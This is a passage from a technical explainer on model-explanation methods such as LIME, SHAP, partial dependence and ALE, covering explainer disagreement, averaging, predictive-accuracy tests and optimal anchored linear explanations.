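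Explainers also disagree because of estimation error, such as the variation that LEAF measures, and because of software. Selbæk and Hammer found that LIME's software for regression stores its coefficients twice, with opposite signs, so reading the more obvious copy reverses the signs in every explanation.

### What disagreement and agreement prove

Explainers can disagree and still all be faithful. In the credit score example, the slopes and the contributions are both exactly right about the same model. A disagreement shows that at least one explainer is unfaithful only when the explainers estimate the same quantity for the same output, with the same baseline, background data and treatment of interactions. If two runs of Kernel SHAP give different values under these conditions, at least one of them is wrong.

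Agreement between explainers doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model either. Let the model be $F = a$, and let an unused feature $b$ be almost a copy of $a$, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.999. At $a = b = 1$, conditional SHAP gives each feature about 0.50. A ridge regression fitted to real rows, with the penalty from the earlier example, gives them 0.48 and 0.47. The two methods work differently and nearly agree, but both give about half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

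Agreement between explainers is better evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. Both methods here are sensitive to correlation, so a third method with the same weakness would add little. Marginal SHAP, which gives 1 and 0, would expose the problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed's warning about agreement between SHAP and gradient methods applies for the same reason.

### Averaging explanations

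Averaging is useful when the explanations differ only because of random error. Averaging 50 independent runs of LIME reduces the random error to about one-seventh of that of a single run. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share, such as a kernel that makes LIME measure the slope in the wrong place.

Averaging explanations that define a feature's effect differently usually produces a number with no useful meaning. For the credit score, averaging the slopes and the contributions gives 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, but −1 is neither the effect of the applicant's short history nor the effect of another year. For $F = a$, averaging marginal and conditional SHAP gives the unused feature 0.25, so the average is less faithful than marginal SHAP alone.

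Another problem with a majority vote is that its result depends on which explainers it includes. Adding SmoothGrad to a set that already contains the gradient contributes another vote based on slopes but little new information about the model.

### Choosing by predictive accuracy

Another approach is to keep the explanation that best predicts the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer turn every explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves, and test how well the sum reproduces the model on new data. Partial dependence and ALE already provide curves. For SHAP, they average the SHAP values of inputs with similar feature values. For LIME, before averaging, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean to put it on the scale of contributions.

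The test used 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Version of the curves | Partial dependence | ALE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.540 |
| Rescaled to fit the model | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| Values shuffled | −0.654 | −0.741 | −0.416 | −0.218 |

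Shuffling the values along each curve sharply lowers the score, so the test is sensitive to an explanation's content. Rescaling helps LIME most, which suggests that its curves have roughly the right shapes but are too flat. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the flatness to the penalty in LIME's regression.

Functional ANOVA implies that centered partial dependence is the best sum of single-feature curves when the features are independent. Consistent with this, partial dependence outperformed SHAP on each of five synthetic datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends entirely on whether the features are dependent. Interactions must also matter, because the two methods give the same centered curves for any purely additive model, even with correlated features.

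The product $3ab$ shows that a misleading curve can score well when features are dependent and interact. If $a$ and $b$ are normal with a correlation of 0.8, both partial dependence curves are flat and score 0. Averaging the marginal SHAP values gives the same parabolas as ALE. The sum of these parabolas scores 0.92 because $a$ and $b$ are usually close to each other, so their product is close to a square. The parabolas predict the model's output well on typical inputs, but they don't show how it changes when only one feature changes.

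A predictive test can also miss credit given to the wrong feature. If $F = a$ and $b$ is a near-copy of $a$, giving each feature half the credit still predicts the output with a score of 0.9995. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise found that accurate prediction did not guarantee a faithful explanation. Selbæk and Hammer warn against an even weaker test, which predicts a new output by averaging the summed SHAP values of nearby inputs. SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so invented values with the same totals would score just as well.

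Other measures of explanation quality can be less reliable. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to explanations or shuffled them, then checked whether six measures gave the originals better scores. Their own measure did so 97% of the time and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, did so 98% of the time, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other. Measures that reward concentrating importance in a few features gave the original a better score only about a third of the time, because noise often makes one feature stand out. Another measure, infidelity, usually gave noisy explanations worse scores than the originals but gave shuffled ones better scores in 65% of cases.

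These tests support using predictive accuracy to reject an explanation that conveys little about the model, but not to choose between slopes and contributions or between marginal and conditional SHAP.

### Optimal local linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compute the best possible linear explanation of a single prediction instead of comparing existing ones. They convert every feature into yes-or-no conditions coded as 1 and −1. The explanation may use at most $k$ conditions and must reproduce the model's output exactly at the input, a requirement they call anchoring. SHAP values satisfy anchoring when the baseline is added, but not when a user keeps only the largest values. In one LEAF example, the top four values gave 0.67 instead of the model's 0.72.

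Koriche and colleagues distinguish fidelity error from relevance error. Fidelity error measures how badly the linear explanation predicts the model's output near the input. Relevance error measures how much the model's output differs among inputs that get the same total from the explanation as the original input does. For example, if the explanation for a decision is high income and low debt, its relevance error is high when many applicants with both get a different decision.

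Minimizing relevance error exactly is intractable for neural networks, so they minimize fidelity error instead and prove that

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error},$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means a narrower neighborhood. With five conditions, the factor is about 1.9 for $\sigma = 2$, but 32 for $\sigma = 0$, when every possible input counts equally. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for narrow neighborhoods. One of their algorithms finds the optimum for the sampled data on problems of moderate size, and a faster one approximates it.

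Both of Koriche and colleagues' algorithms had lower relevance error than LIME and MAPLE in the experiments. LIME stayed within the limit on conditions but did not match the model's output at the input, and MAPLE exceeded the limit. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to its lack of an anchoring constraint. The comparison favors their algorithms because neither LIME nor MAPLE was designed to meet both requirements.

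An optimal explanation can still give a feature the wrong weight. For example, the model $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2$ outputs 0.9 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. If all four inputs are equally likely and an explanation can use only one condition, the best anchored explanation is $0.9x_1$, which gives $x_1$ the whole output although its true weight is 0.5. Without anchoring, the best one-condition explanation that uses $x_1$ is $0.5x_1$, which has the correct weight but misses the output by 0.4.

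The relevance error is 0.08 in both cases because it depends on which inputs the explanation groups together, not on the size of the weight. A user therefore can't use it to tell whether $x_1$ contributed 0.5 or 0.9. Allowing a second condition removes the conflict, since $0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2$ is then both anchored and correct.
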